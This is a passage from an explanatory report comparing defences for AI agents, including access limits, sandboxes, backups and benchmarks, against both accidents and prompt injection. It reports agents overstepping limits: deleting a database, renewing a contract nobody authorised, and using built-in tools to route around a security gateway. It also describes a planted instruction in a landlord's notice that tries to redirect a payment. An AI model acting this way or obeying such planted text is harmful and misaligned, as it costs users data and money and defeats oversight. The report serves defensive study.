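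| Action classifier, such as auto mode | Exceeding scope | Prompt injection, exfiltration | Harm the user clearly ordered; errors in routine edits |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Exfiltration | Exceeding scope, prompt injection | Harm done with access the task really needs |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Exfiltration | Theft by prompt injection | Deletion; leaks through permitted services |
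| Confirming irreversible actions | Exceeding scope | Misuse, prompt injection | Careless approval; side effects the request doesn't show |
| Backups and undo | Deletion through exceeding scope or misuse | Destructive injection | Leaks and payments; corruption found after the backups expire |
| Checkpoints and independent verification | Compounding errors | Misuse with unexpected effects | Irreversible acts between checks |

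No row covers all five failures. Defences against injection help least with accidents, and backups don't help with stolen data. A company can therefore spend heavily on several products for the same threat and still lose its database to a mistaken command.

### Tests that assume an attacker

Benchmarks have similar gaps, and developers may mistake a good score for general safety. Kumar and colleagues compared their incident registry with InjecAgent, a widely cited 2024 benchmark that combines 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacker instructions. All 1,054 resulting cases involve an attacker, whereas the registry contains 92 failures with no attacker. The benchmark's cases also correspond to only three of the registry's 12 kinds of agent system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

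That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because robots and vehicles account for nearly half of those 92 failures. InjecAgent is also meant to test injection, so that focus is hardly a flaw. The problem arises when a company uses such a test to decide whether an agent is safe to deploy, because an agent that resists all 1,054 attacks could still delete the wrong files.

A review of 50 papers by Chen and colleagues, mostly on agent security, shows a similar emphasis in the wider research. The most studied area, with 17 papers, was the boundary between outside content and the agent, where injection enters. None of the ten benchmarks covered measured whether an agent used tools beyond its declared scope, or how long recovery took after an attack. Of the 12 defences, 11 controlled the agent's use of tools, but only two dealt with recovery, and only in part.

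Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 studies that carried out attacks on agents and released some of their materials. The studies concentrated on prompts, memory and tools, and 16 tested only single agents. Long-running tasks and failures of human oversight received less attention. Only seven studies tested a defence.

Neither review can show that researchers as a whole neglect accidents, because both looked for work on security, a field that usually starts by assuming an attacker. Baek and colleagues also required each of the 22 studies to include an attack. Work by Yang and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues shows that research on accidents is growing, but a company whose security team reads mainly security papers would encounter much less of it.

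Attack-based tests can give an incomplete picture even of protection against attackers. In one banking task, an agent reads a landlord's notice and updates the user's rent payment. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect a different payment to the attacker. If the model ignores the instruction, the test records a success for the defence, even if the defence would have allowed the transfer.

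*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by presenting the defence with actions that the agent never tried. It measures how many unnecessary actions the defence would permit, giving more weight to harmful ones. The method covers excess access whether an attacker or an overeager agent might use it, so the results are useful under more than one threat model.

### Does limiting access work against every cause?

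Developers could try to avoid choosing between accidents and attacks by limiting what agents can reach, since the same permissions make both possible. Help Net Security reports that OWASP concludes from the Replit deletion that containing the two is a single job. Willison worries more about injection than accidents, but he also favours limiting access, because the newest models have proved very good at getting through firewalls when they treat the source of their instructions as trusted. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if triggered in the wrong way.

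To apply this idea, OpenAI's guide recommends that companies identify the worst outcome an agent could bring about before another, independent decision is required. That outcome is the same whether the agent is mistaken or manipulated. For a coding agent that can propose changes but not merge them, the worst outcome inside the codebase is a bad proposal.

The guide also draws on the zero-trust standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which a system checks each request even if it comes from inside the network. The standard started from a narrower threat, that intruders may already be inside. OpenAI also applies the approach to agents that make mistakes. NIST has begun an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its choice of threats could matter a great deal, because many companies will build the defences a standard specifies.

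Limiting an agent's access works best when the task doesn't need that access, and less well when the harmful action uses the same tool as the legitimate one. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays invoices notices a subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised a new contract. In the rent example, the legitimate payment and the fraudulent one use the same banking function with different details. A useful limit would have to specify which payments the agent may change, so someone has to know the rules and write them down.

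Limits also have to cover every way an agent can carry out a restricted action. Kodathala tested an external gateway with two agent programs whose built-in tools were still switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway.

The biggest drawback of sandboxing is that it makes agents less useful. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests and software builds, and repeated offers to run the command outside the sandbox encouraged users to turn it off. Files inside the sandbox were still exposed to accidents.

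A poorly matched threat model can make a defence block more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system that, at its strictest setting, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. In 14 of those cases, a classifier trained to spot the wording of prompt injections mistook ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, for attacks. At the default setting, which skips that classifier for the actions it tends to misjudge, the system blocked none of the 50.

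But stricter limits don't always make agents less useful. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including auto mode. Two of them left almost the same amount of unnecessary access open, but agents completed a share of ordinary tasks 37 percentage points higher under the slightly stricter one. Careful design can therefore recover much of the lost usefulness.

Access limits help least against compounding errors. An agent that prepares sales reports must be able to write to them, and the same permission lets it enter a wrong total. For the other failures, access limits are a good place to start, but a company still has to decide which ones to build first. A company that fears theft most will start by restricting outgoing connections, while one that fears accidents most will start by restricting the right to delete and keeping backups for the deletions it has to allow.
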